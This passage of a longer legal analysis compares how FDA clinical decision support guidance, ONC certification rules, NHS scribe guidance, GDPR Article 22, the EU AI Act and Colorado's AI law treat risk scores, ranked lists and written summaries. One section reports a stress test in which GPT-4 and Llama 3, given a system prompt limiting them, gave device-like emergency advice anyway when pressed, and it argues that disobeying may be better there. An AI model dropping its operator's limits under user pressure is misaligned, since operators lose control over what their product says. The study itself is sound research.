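In US law, software intended to help a doctor diagnose or treat a patient is normally a medical device, and its maker may need clearance or approval before selling it. The software is not regulated as a device if it meets four conditions, one of which is that the doctor can check the basis for its recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, used to say that a risk score automatically failed one of the other conditions, while a written summary could pass. It dropped that statement in January 2026, so regulation now depends less on the form of the output and more on whether the doctor can check it.

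### The four conditions

Congress created the exemption in 2016. It appears in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which is part of the U.S. Code, and it covers clinical decision support, meaning software that gives a health professional information or recommendations about a patient's care. The software must meet all of these conditions:

- **Inputs:** its purpose does not include acquiring, processing or analysing a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
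- **Information:** its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, either about a patient or from sources such as studies and guidelines.
- **Recommendations:** its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- **Review:** its purpose includes enabling the professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

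The exemption depends more on what the software is for than on the form of its output, and its conditions do not mention scores, rankings or text. The wider definition of a device also depends on purpose, since it covers only software intended for medical use. A general chatbot therefore does not become a device just because a doctor pastes in a patient's notes. Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*, from a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that health care providers increasingly use such models for clinical decisions. It adds that a model marketed for this purpose would probably be a device.

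The input condition depends on what a model analyzes, regardless of its output. A model that analyzes a radiologist's report can meet the condition, but one that analyzes the scan itself can't, even if both produce the same sentence about a suspicious lesion. The FDA treats one blood glucose result from a laboratory as medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous monitor as a pattern. Many language models now accept images, so a vendor may have to block image uploads to keep its product exempt.

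Whether a model meets the information condition depends partly on where it gets its medical knowledge. The FDA expects general medical information to be "independently verified and validated", as studies and clinical guidelines are. If the model looks up a current guideline and quotes it, its maker can cite that guideline as the source. It is harder for the maker to show that an answer rests on accepted evidence when the model draws on its training, which included text of mixed quality.

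Advice to patients does not meet the recommendation condition. The FDA considers software that makes recommendations to patients or their carers a device, whether it returns a number or a page of text. In May 2026, Martin and Peile argued on similar grounds in *AI in Medicine* that ChatGPT Health was an unregulated device and that the FDA should step in. They said its intended use included diagnosis from symptoms. OpenAI would have to contest that claim, since the format of ChatGPT Health's answers would not help its case.

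### Checking the basis of a recommendation

The review condition is the hardest for a language model to meet. The FDA recommends that the maker identify the intended users and patients, list the inputs, and describe in plain language how it developed and validated the software. The output should also show relevant facts about the patient, including any missing or unexpected data. The FDA does not think software for urgent decisions can meet this condition, because the doctor is unlikely to have time for a review.

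"The basis" of a recommendation could mean the evidence that supports it or whatever led the software to make it. The two are the same in a program that applies a published guideline step by step, but they can differ in a language model, as the experiments on misleading hints showed.

If supporting evidence is enough, a language model can provide it. Suppose it recommends an antibiotic, quotes the guideline it relied on, and lists the patient's symptoms and earlier prescriptions. The doctor can open the guideline and the record and decide whether the advice follows from them. As when assessing a colleague's advice, the doctor doesn't need to know how the model works internally.

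The FDA has moved towards this reading. Its 2022 guidance asked makers for background on "algorithm logic or methods", as well as on inputs, datasets and validation. The equivalent passage in the 2026 guidance asks for background on "underlying sources" and warns against overloading the user with information. However, one of its examples still requires more than evidence. The software in that example suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, and its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. It fails the review condition for three reasons:

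- The doctor can't tell which parts of the record it considered.
- The doctor has no details of the training and validation data, such as patients' ethnicity and breast density.
- The doctor can't learn "the key variables that influenced the recommendations".

A language model can always list some key variables, but its maker would need evidence that they are the right ones. The data requirement could be just as hard to meet. A vendor that builds on another company's general model may not know what data that model was trained on, and no validation study can cover every question a doctor might type.

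A doctor can check each sentence of a written summary against the record, but omissions like those Rickman found are harder to catch, because finding them means reading the whole record, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary. The guidance recommends telling the doctor when input data is missing, but it says much less about data that the model received and left out of the summary.

### What changed between 2022 and 2026

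FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) was the agency's first final guidance on the four conditions. It interpreted the recommendation condition narrowly. Software failed if it gave "a specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive", because the FDA thought such software directed doctors instead of supporting their own judgment. A specific output included "a risk probability or risk score for a specific disease or condition", according to Innolitics' *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022), a consultancy's transcript that covers the 2022 version despite its title.

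The FDA's reason was automation bias, the tendency of people to follow a machine's output when other evidence should lead them to question it. In its guidance, the FDA said this bias was more likely when software gave a single answer than when it gave a list of options or complete information. Lists of options, ranked or unranked, could therefore meet the recommendation condition, as could "patient data reports and summaries".

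This came close to regulating software by the form of its output, although the statute contains no such rule. A model that returned "18%" failed, while one that set out the facts behind the figure could pass. But the FDA also treated a statement that a patient "may exhibit signs" of a disease as a specific output, so a tentative diagnosis in the middle of a paragraph counted as much as a number did.

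Critics of the 2022 guidance, including the current chair of the Senate's health committee, argued that some of its limits had no clear basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Their argument has some merit for risk scores, because the statute exempts software that provides recommendations and does not say that a recommendation must come with alternatives.

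FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) replaced the earlier guidance on January 6, 2026. The agency reissued it on January 29 with a small correction. The full text, as transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), differs from the 2022 version in several ways that matter for written advice:

| | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score or probability | Expressly a specific output, so it fails the recommendation condition | No such statement |
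| One specific recommendation | Fails the recommendation condition | Still fails, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions |
| Urgent decisions | Fail both the recommendation and review conditions | Fail the review condition |
| Automation bias | More likely with a single answer, and more likely under time pressure | More likely under time pressure |

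The 2026 version is not entirely consistent about urgency. It no longer mentions urgency when explaining the recommendation condition, but some of its examples of urgent software still fail "Criterion 3 or 4", the recommendation or review condition.

Lawyers disagree about how large the revision is. The full title of Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental, whereas Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call them more than minor and find it unusual that the FDA made them without asking for public comment. For a company selling a conventional risk calculator, Gonzalez and Newberger are surely right. The change does less for a company selling a language model, because the review condition remains and may be hard for the model to meet. The guidance contains little about such models. It lists "AI/ML techniques"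 among the methods that makers might describe, but none of its examples is expressly about a language model.

The FDA dropped its statement about risk scores, but that did not make them exempt. It now lists its example of software that predicts future cardiovascular events among the functions for which it will not enforce the rules. It would have had no reason to do so if it thought that a risk prediction met all four conditions for exemption.

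### Enforcement discretion

Enforcement discretion is a regulator's announced choice not to enforce a requirement that still applies in law. Congress excluded software that meets the four conditions from the definition of a device. The FDA still considers software that gives a single recommendation to be a device, so its maker still has legal duties, but the agency does not intend to enforce them.

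An exemption is more secure than enforcement discretion. The Secretary of Health and Human Services would have to give notice, take comments, and issue a final order finding that exempt software was reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences before bringing it back under device regulation. The FDA could end enforcement discretion by publishing new guidance, and the January revision shows that it can do this without consulting anyone first. Guidance does not bind the agency or anyone else. The difference might also matter to a hospital if its contracts or insurance treat medical devices separately from other software.

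In one of its examples, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that uses a radiologist's written findings to generate "a proposed summary of the clinical findings" for the patient's report, a task that language models do well. The summary includes a specific diagnostic recommendation based on clinical guidelines, and a professional should review, revise and finalise it.

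Small changes to the product alter that result, even when the summary looks the same on the doctor's screen:

- If the software analyses the scan as well as the radiologist's findings, it is a device and the FDA will regulate it as one.
- If it bases the recommendation on information that nobody can trace to accepted sources, it is likewise a device that the FDA will regulate.
- If it leaves out the recommendation and only summarises the findings, it may be exempt altogether, since patient summaries can meet the recommendation condition.

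Only the third change would be visible in the output. An inspector would have to check the model's inputs and sources to detect the others. The second is a particular problem for language models, because a model may cite a guideline correctly in one report and rely on imperfect recall of its training data in the next.

The example also assumes that someone will revise the draft. The guidance is based on what the maker intends, so the software's legal status does not obviously change if a radiologist signs every draft unread.

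### A breathless patient

A hypothetical patient shows how the two versions of the guidance treat different outputs. A woman of 61 tells her family doctor that she gets out of breath on the stairs. Her record shows rising blood pressure, many years of smoking that ended in 2019, and a raised level of BNP, a hormone that the heart releases under strain. She does not need emergency care. The doctor's software reads only the written record and could return any of these:

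- **Risk score:** "18% risk of a cardiovascular event within five years."
- **Ranked list:** "Consider (1) an echocardiogram, (2) a lung function test, (3) a change of blood pressure medication."
- **Single recommendation:** "Order an echocardiogram."
- **Narrative summary:** "Blood pressure has risen over three visits and BNP is above the normal range. She stopped smoking in 2019 and is now breathless on the stairs."

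If the software meets the other three conditions, the recommendation condition produces these results:

| Output | Under the 2022 guidance | Under the 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score | Device | Probably still a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules |
| Ranked list | Not a device | Not a device |
| Single recommendation | Device | Device, with enforcement discretion if no other option is clinically appropriate |
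| Narrative summary | Probably not a device | Probably not a device |

How the FDA treats a risk score depends on the period the score covers. The agency says its cardiovascular example would not apply to software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Such software could produce the same number, but the doctor would have little time to question it.

Software that gives a single recommendation is harder to classify. An echocardiogram is an obvious test for a breathless patient with raised BNP, but some doctors would also want a lung function test if the patient used to smoke. If both tests are appropriate, software that recommends only one falls outside the FDA's stated enforcement discretion. A vendor might respond by having the model always add a second option, even a weak one. The output would then be a list, but the doctor would probably still order the first test on it.

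The appropriate number of options also varies between patients. The FDA accepts this in an example of software that usually offers several diagnoses but gives one when the alternatives are "highly improbable". This suits a language model, which can write as many options as a case needs, but the maker has to rely on the model to identify correctly when only one is plausible.

The summary is the least likely of the four to be regulated, as long as it contains only facts. If it ended with "this pattern suggests early heart failure", it would contain a specific diagnostic output, which would have made the whole function a device under the 2022 guidance. Under the 2026 guidance, the function would need enforcement discretion, which would be doubtful here because lung disease could also explain her breathlessness. Even the factual version is only "probably" exempt, because the FDA's examples of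 summaries are modest. One recommends assessments before discharge, and another helps assemble discharge papers.

The review condition could change the result in every row. The doctor can check the summary by opening the record, and the ranked list against a guideline if the software cites one. The maker of a conventional calculator can disclose how it weighs blood pressure and smoking, and report how often its predictions came true. If a language model simply writes "18%", there may be no formula to disclose and no validation study behind the figure. The software would then fail the review condition and also lose the FDA's enforcement discretion, which is available only to software that otherwise meets the conditions.

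### Can instructions keep a model exempt?

A vendor might try to stay within the exemption by telling the model what it may say. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested whether general language models could be induced to give advice that would make the models medical devices, in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*. The details here come from the 2024 preprint, *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*.

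The models tested were the May 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3. The opening prompt described each model as a decision support tool in a doctor's office that the FDA had not authorised as a device. The model could therefore only support or provide recommendations to a professional, not replace or direct the professional's judgment. The prompt also stated that a specific diagnosis or treatment directive would break these rules, especially in an emergency.

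Each model then received three requests in the same conversation. The first asked about preventive care for a hypothetical patient. The second described an emergency: cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis, stroke or opioid overdose. The third was a plea from a "desperate intern" who did not know what to do. The researchers ran each of the five scenarios five times, which gave 25 responses per model to each request. These are the shares that they classed as device-like:

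| Request | GPT-4 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 52% |
| Desperate intern | 80% | 36% |

The zero for Llama 3 is based only on its final text. In four responses on preventive care, it began to give device-like advice and then replaced it with a refusal. A filter seems to have checked the text after the model wrote it. Such a filter might control a product better than a prompt does, but the doctor could still have read the advice before it disappeared.

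Weissman and colleagues judged all the models' suggestions clinically appropriate, but either that judgment was lenient or the preprint's table of selected recommendations contains a mistake. The table lists aspirin as Llama 3's advice for anaphylaxis, stroke and opioid overdose. Aspirin does not treat anaphylaxis or an overdose, and it could make a stroke worse if the cause is bleeding.

The experiment covers two old models and five scenarios, so its percentages are weak evidence about products on sale at the end of 2026. The scenarios are also ones in which disobeying instructions may be the better response. If a model had followed its instructions and not suggested naloxone, the standard antidote to an opioid overdose, someone might have died.

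The models' answers were not illegal, because device status depends on intended use and neither OpenAI nor Meta had offered these models as clinical decision support. The phrase "device-like output" in the journal article's title is more accurate than the preprint's reference to non-compliance.

The result still matters for a vendor that does intend its product for doctors, because a user's question can draw out a type of answer that the vendor meant to exclude. A conventional risk calculator doesn't have this problem, since it can't start recommending intravenous antibiotics. The 2026 guidance would not exempt a product that gives urgent advice either, because such advice still fails the review condition.

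Weissman and colleagues suggest that the FDA may need a new way to authorise decision support with no single intended use, perhaps by assessing the company instead of each product. They acknowledge that nobody knows how best to test the safety and effectiveness of such general software. The FDA has also requested information on generative AI, according to a notice on *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*, a page from the life sciences insurer Medmarc. The request does not itself change any company's duties.

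### The health records rule

A separate federal rule does list output types. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a certification programme for electronic health record software. ONC's *Decision support interventions* defines a predictive decision support intervention as technology that supports decisions using models that "derive relationships from training data". The technology's output must result in "prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation, or analysis".

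This rule also depends on the form of the output, but it covers much more than New York City's. A language model derives relationships from training data, and a summary that assesses a patient's condition is an evaluation. Even the factual summary of the breathless patient might count as an analysis, since the model had to select the relevant facts. ONC lets developers decide whether a product's output counts and does not assess individual products.

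The duties also suited text better than a bias audit does. From January 2025, developers had to give users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supplied, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a physician's blog. These covered who built and funded the tool, what data it learned from, how well it performed and its known risks, which developers also had to manage. Almost all of this information describes the tool rather than its individual outputs, so a developer could supply it for a model that writes paragraphs, although measuring performance would take more work. The duties did not cover tools that a hospital obtained elsewhere and connected to its records system.

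ONC has now abolished these duties. It first proposed to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, along with the requirements for what it calls AI "model cards". The final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), published on October 28, removes only 14 criteria and revises seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). It still removes the model card requirements, and Nonalgorithmic gives December 28, 2026 as the date when the source attributes and the risk management duty both end.

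The definition is not among the terms that the final rule lists for revision, so it may survive with very few requirements that depend on it. Vendors of written summaries would then have no reason to argue about whether a summary is an "analysis".

According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC found that clinicians rarely opened the model cards and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. ONC also considered the safety of algorithms a matter for the FDA and for a federal rule against discrimination in health care. None of these reasons for removing the cards concerned the form of the output. Most public comments on the cards opposed removing them. Some pointed out that the cards' main readers were the hospital staff who choose and monitor software, which is a good answer to the complaint that doctors did not read them during appointments.

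Nonalgorithmic slightly overstates the loss of protection when it argues that the discrimination rule is now the only federal protection for the many tools that fall outside FDA review. A tool that relies on the section 520 exemption must still let doctors review the basis for its recommendations, and the FDA recommends describing the training data and validation to help them do so. But the maker decides whether it has met this requirement, and the FDA does not check exempt software before a hospital buys it. Hospitals can still demand the old information in their purchase contracts.

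### Note-taking tools in the United Kingdom

British guidance is stricter about summaries in one respect. NHS England's 2025 guidance covers ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes. Under this guidance, a tool that only produces a transcript for a clinician to check is unlikely to be a medical device, but one that uses generative AI to summarise the conversation probably is.

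New York City's hiring rule also exempts transcription, but it leaves the status of summaries unclear. The British approach takes account of the choices involved in deciding what a summary keeps, even when it contains no score or recommendation. It would cover the factual summary of the breathless patient if a scribe drafted it from her appointment, whereas the FDA would probably exempt the same four facts.

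## Does European law look at the score or at how it is used?

European Union law depends mainly on how people use an AI system's output, not on whether the output is a number. Two EU laws matter most for written assessments. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts automated decisions about people and has applied since 2018. The AI Act imposes duties on AI systems for high-risk uses, including hiring and credit, but those duties do not start until December 2027. Both laws can cover a written evaluation of a person, but they may not cover a summary that only reports facts. New York City's hiring law may not cover such a summary either.

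### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 applies to "a decision based solely on automated processing", including profiling, that has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It doesn't list any forms of output. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the EU's highest court treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so the person does not have to invoke it.

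The word "solely" seems to leave a large gap. In ordinary lending, a credit agency calculates a score and a bank decides on the loan. The agency can argue that it made no decision, and the bank can argue that one of its employees made the decision.

The leading case on this gap is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as *SCHUFA*, after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a consumer a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the consumer asked SCHUFA about the score, it described its method in broad terms but would not disclose the factors or their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. A German court asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

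The Court held that it was. The law firm commentary TLT's *SCHUFA case* sets out how the Court applied the article's three conditions:

- **A decision:** the GDPR does not define the word, and the Court read it broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay.
- **Solely automated:** SCHUFA's calculation was profiling, and no person took part in it.
- **A significant effect:** a poor score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases".

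The Court also worried that if it treated the score as a mere "preparatory act", the consumer could get no useful explanation from either SCHUFA or the bank. SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic of a decision it had not made. The bank would have to explain its own decision, if that was automated, but would not normally know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the passage.

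Verfassungsblog (2023), a site on constitutional law, points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how lenders behave. The same score is therefore an automated decision at a bank that refuses nearly everyone with a poor score, but not at a bank that treats it as a minor factor. The agency's duties then depend on how its customers use the score, which the agency may not be able to observe.

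### Would the ruling cover a written memo?

Most of the Court's reasoning still applies if a vendor gathers information on borrowers and sells lenders written memos instead of scores. The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate someone, for example her economic situation or reliability, and it does not require a number. The Court's concern about circumvention applies even more strongly, because if memos were exempt, an agency could avoid the duty to explain by replacing a low probability with "unlikely to keep up the payments".

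The simplest objection is that the Court answered a question only about a "probability value". A later court could limit the ruling to such values, but it would need a reason to treat a free-text recommendation differently when lenders respond to both in the same way.

A better objection is that lenders may not respond to a memo as they do to a score. The memo on the mortgage applicant calls her recent record "hard to judge" and suggests a larger deposit. The loan officer could refuse her, ask for the deposit, or decide that her salary matters more. Unlike a bare score, the memo also gives reasons that the officer can check and reject.

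It is also harder to prove that a lender draws strongly on text than on a score. A court can ask how many applicants below a certain score got loans, but before it can do the same with memos, somebody has to decide which ones are unfavourable. Suppose readers who do not know the outcomes classify 200 memos as unfavourable. If the lender refused 190 of those applicants (95%), that is close to "almost all cases". If it refused 110 (55%), its officers were probably weighing other evidence. The lender could dispute the classification in either case, especially for memos as ambiguous as the mortgage applicant's.

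The ruling probably extends to memos that clearly recommend refusal, if the lender nearly always follows them. It is much less likely to extend to factual summaries, because they contain little that could count as a decision.

A lender that runs its own model makes the final decision and can obtain information about the model, so the gap between two companies that concerned the Court does not arise. The main question is then whether the officer really decides. An officer who reads the memo and sometimes disagrees would probably keep the lender outside Article 22, but one who signs every recommendation unread would not, because European data protection authorities do not count a token signature as human involvement.

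Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments to EU digital law, part of which became law in July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). That part amends the AI Act and two product safety laws, not Article 22. A separate proposal in the package would let a company make an automated decision that is necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would make automated refusals easier to justify but would not redefine "decision", so the argument about memos would remain.

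### What the AI Act covers

The AI Act's definition of an AI system lists types of output but excludes very few. It covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". A language model's prose is content, and "such as" makes the list illustrative. Whether a system is high-risk then depends on its intended use, and Annex III lists the high-risk uses.

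The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) clearly interpret the hiring entry as including prose. They define evaluating a candidate as making any assessment of suitability, merit or potential, including "qualitative judgements derived from data inputs". The assessment must appreciably influence the process, but it does not have to determine who gets the job.

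The credit entry covers systems that "evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score". The draft guidelines treat these as alternatives, so a system that assesses whether someone can and will repay is covered even if it produces no score, whether a number, a ranking or a label. The mortgage lender that replaced scores with memos would therefore still have a system covered by this entry, whereas in the United States it could avoid several rules on scores. The entry does not cover fraud detection, lending to companies or, in the Commission's view, special loans for travel.

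Employers and lenders cannot avoid the Act by having a person make the final decision. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) summarises the Commission's position as "There is NO human-in-the-loop exemption". In New York, by contrast, a score can fall outside the law if a recruiter's opinion carries equal weight.

The Act gives weight to the provider's intended use. A general chatbot is not a high-risk system just because a recruiter could paste a résumé into it. But a company that repurposes a general system for a high-risk use can take on the provider's duties. An employer that sets up a chatbot to assess every applicant may have taken on those duties without realising it.

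Annex III covers little of the software that doctors use. It includes emergency triage and systems that decide who is eligible for public health care, but not ordinary advice on diagnosis or treatment. Software that gives such advice can still be high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale. For the breathless patient's summary, the main question in Europe is therefore whether the software is a device, as it is in the United States.

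### The exception for preparatory tasks

A system with a use listed in Annex III is not high-risk if its provider can show that it meets one of four conditions in Article 6(3) and does not profile people. The system must be intended to do one of these things:

- **Perform a narrow procedural task**, such as sorting documents by type or finding duplicates.
- **Improve finished human work**, such as polishing a text that a person has already drafted.
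- **Detect patterns in past decisions**, such as inconsistent grading by a teacher, without replacing or influencing the original assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
- **Perform a preparatory task** for an assessment, such as indexing or searching files.

The preparatory exception again makes it unclear whether a summary counts. The European Commission would apply the exception to general, supplementary information but not to "a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case". Like New York's rule, this seems to separate factual summaries from evaluative ones. None of the draft's hiring examples is a written summary of an application. The closest is a system that organises information from CVs in a searchable database, and the Commission would exempt that system.

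The draft does discuss summaries in its examples on public benefits. One system summarises medical reports for an official who decides whether to grant health care benefits. Another transcribes and summarises an official's conversation with an applicant. The Commission would exempt both, because in the first case the official has to review the relevant information in the reports, and in the second the official was present at the conversation and can check the summary.

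These examples give a vendor of résumé summaries only weak support. In both, the official knows the original material, whereas recruiters often use summaries to avoid reading the applications. If a recruiter reads nothing else, the summary determines what they know about the applicant, so it is hard to call the summary preparation.

The vendor could instruct recruiters to read every application in full. The Commission warns that a provider cannot exempt a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement", but its example about medical reports depends on such a requirement. The final guidelines would be clearer if they explained when a requirement to check the source is enough to exempt a system.

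The draft is inconsistent about selection too. Under the draft, a system goes beyond a narrow procedural task if it categorises information as "useful" or "less useful" for the person making the assessment. A summary does this implicitly whenever it keeps one fact and drops another, yet the draft counts the summary of medical reports as both a narrow procedural task and a preparatory one. The omissions found in Rickman's study of care records show that the selection itself can matter, though the Commission may regard it as harmless when someone checks the source.

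Vendors also can't avoid the rules by splitting a product into parts. If one component writes factual summaries and another uses them to rank applicants, the Commission would assess the two together. The summariser could lose its exemption even if it would have qualified on its own.

Under the rules described in the draft, a provider that relies on an exception must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. Regulators can reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the Act. This is an advantage over New York, where an employer that considers its summaries exempt does not have to tell anyone.

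### What the profiling rule changes

A system that profiles people is always high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III of the AI Act, even if it performs only a preparatory task. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which the European Commission interprets as requiring a prediction, assessment or judgement about a person. Merely grouping people by age or sex is not necessarily profiling.

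This rule removes the exception for most summaries that employers would find useful. A model that is meant to describe applicants as "a careful bookkeeper" or "well suited to the role" is profiling them. Its vendor cannot claim the exception by arguing that those phrases make up a small part of a mostly factual text, or that recruiters give them little weight. Instructing the model to avoid such phrases would help only if the instruction worked, and the experiments on clinical advice showed that such instructions can fail.

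The rule doesn't clearly cover a summary that only reports facts. According to the draft, software that displays someone's "unaltered employment history" may not count as evaluating candidates. The payroll applicant's summary is closer to an evaluation because it emphasizes her career gap.

The Commission gives the example of background-check software that may return a risk score, a category such as "high risk", or alerts about potential issues, including "unexplained employment gaps". It concludes that this software profiles people and does not qualify for any exception. An alert about a gap can be entirely factual, but singling it out as an issue involves a judgement. An applicant could argue that a prose summary that dwells on her gap involves the same judgement. The vendor would reply that the background-check software searches for problems, whereas its own product only condenses a document.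 That reply is weaker if the model has been instructed to look for gaps than if it mentions them only in passing.

The table shows how both laws apply to the payroll applicant's four possible outputs. The Article 22 column covers the case where an outside vendor produces the output and a rejection affects her significantly.

| Output | Article 22 of the GDPR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 62 | Applies if the employer rejects nearly everyone with a low score | High-risk |
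| "Do not interview" | Applies if the employer nearly always follows the label | High-risk |
| Summary with no recommendation | Doubtful, because it is hard to identify a decision in the text | High-risk if the system evaluates her or singles out the gap as a problem; possibly exempt if it only reports facts and the recruiter also reads the application |
| Drafted rationale for rejection | Applies if the model writes it before the decision and the employer nearly always accepts it | High-risk if the model writes it before the decision; uncertain if the model writes it afterwards |

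The uncertainty about rationales written after a decision comes from the exception for improving finished work. In the Commission's closest example, managers decide on promotions and write their own justifications, and an AI system then improves the wording. The system is exempt partly because it does not "create new content". A model that invents reasons for a recruiter who has written none creates new content, so this exception would not cover it. The provider could still argue that the recruiter has already chosen the candidate by then and that the tool plays no part in the choice.

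### The delay and the missing standards

These high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply to Annex III systems from August 2, 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on July 8, changed the timetable. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*. The Commission had wanted the start to depend on the readiness of supporting measures, but the final text sets fixed delays, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

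The Commission's guidelines could also change before then. The consultation on the draft closed on July 23, 2026. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a vendor's blog, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year. Even that version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The EU AI Act's duties suit free-text output better than New York's bias audit does. A provider must manage risks, examine its data for possible bias, document the system, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee it. An employer or lender must tell applicants that it uses the system and assign competent people to oversee it. None of these duties requires a score for every applicant. Before lenders start using a system to evaluate people's creditworthiness, they must also assess its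 effects on fundamental rights. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is seeking comments on a template for these assessments until January 15, 2027.

But providers still have to show that a system is accurate and has no unacceptable bias, which is as hard to do for written output in Europe as it is in New York. Technical standards are supposed to explain how. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and European Parliament Research counted only one published standard, on quality management, by October 2026. The delay gives the standards bodies time to specify how to test written assessments, if they choose to.

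The July regulation makes it easier to get the kind of demographic data that many New York audits lacked. European law generally restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, but the original AI Act made an exception for providers that needed it to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems. The July regulation extends this exception to organisations that use those systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems, where the data is strictly necessary and safeguards are in place. An employer could therefore use applicants' ethnicity to check whether its summaries describe some groups less favourably, even if the summariser turned out not to be high-risk.

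## Do laws built on influence over a decision escape the problem?

Such laws escape only part of the problem. Colorado's new AI law, which applies from January 1, 2027, covers software that materially influences an important decision about a person. Its basic definition includes almost any output, including prose. But its exclusions exempt many summaries unless they contain a score, a recommendation or some "other inference", so the form of the output still matters. Someone also has to prove that the output influenced the decision, and the company that made the decision holds most of the evidence.

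### Colorado's second attempt

In 2024 Colorado passed what the legal blog Byte Back (2026) calls the first comprehensive state AI law. It required developers of "high-risk" AI systems, and deployers (the organisations that use them), to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. A system was high-risk if it made a consequential decision or was a "substantial factor" in one. The definition of "substantial factor" expressly included "content" that someone used as a basis for the decision, so a written summary would easily have qualified.

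The 2024 act never took effect. Legislators introduced its replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1, 2026. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and the governor signed it on May 14, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act, publishes draft rules* says developers' duties under the new act are much narrower than the old duty of care. Developers must give deployers documentation on the system's intended uses, training data and known limitations. Deployers must tell people that they use the system, and must keep records for three years. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain it and the system's role in it. The person can then ask for wrong data to be corrected and for a human to reconsider the decision.

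None of these duties requires a selection rate or a median, so companies can carry them out for systems that write paragraphs. However, the act does not require anyone to test a system for bias, so an employer could comply fully and never discover that its system's summaries mention women's career gaps more often than men's.

The act matters more for employers and lenders than for doctors. Its main sections do not apply to health care providers in Colorado covered by federal health privacy law, except when they make employment decisions. These providers must give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies. They must disclose more only when they use a covered system to decide who is eligible for financial assistance, such as discounted care. The breathless patient would therefore have no right under the act to an explanation of how a summary affected her care.

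Enforcement is in some doubt. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that enforcement is suspended because xAI, the AI company Elon Musk founded, sued in April over the 2024 act. The legislature has since repealed that act, so xAI would have to show that its objections also apply to the replacement. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reports that a federal proposal against state AI laws also singled out the 2024 act, even though Colorado had already repealed it. On November 20, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still treated January 1 as the compliance deadline.

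### How output form comes back

Colorado's definition of automated decision-making technology (ADMT) covers predictions, recommendations, classifications, rankings, scores and "other information that is used to make, guide, or assist a decision". The payroll applicant's summary clearly meets this definition, so nobody has to decide, as they would in New York, whether two paragraphs about her career are a prediction.

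Three exclusions then narrow the act's coverage of prose:

- **Summarising and drafting tools:** ADMT does not include a tool that someone uses "solely" for tasks such as summarising, translating or drafting, where the purpose is "human review of administrative processing".
- **Summaries without a judgement:** a decision is not consequential if the system only summarises, organises or presents information for human review. This exclusion is lost if the system produces "a score, ranking, recommendation, classification, prediction, or other inference" that materially influences the outcome.
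- **General conversational systems:** ADMT does not include technology that talks to consumers in natural language, if nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and its use policy prohibits using its content in them.

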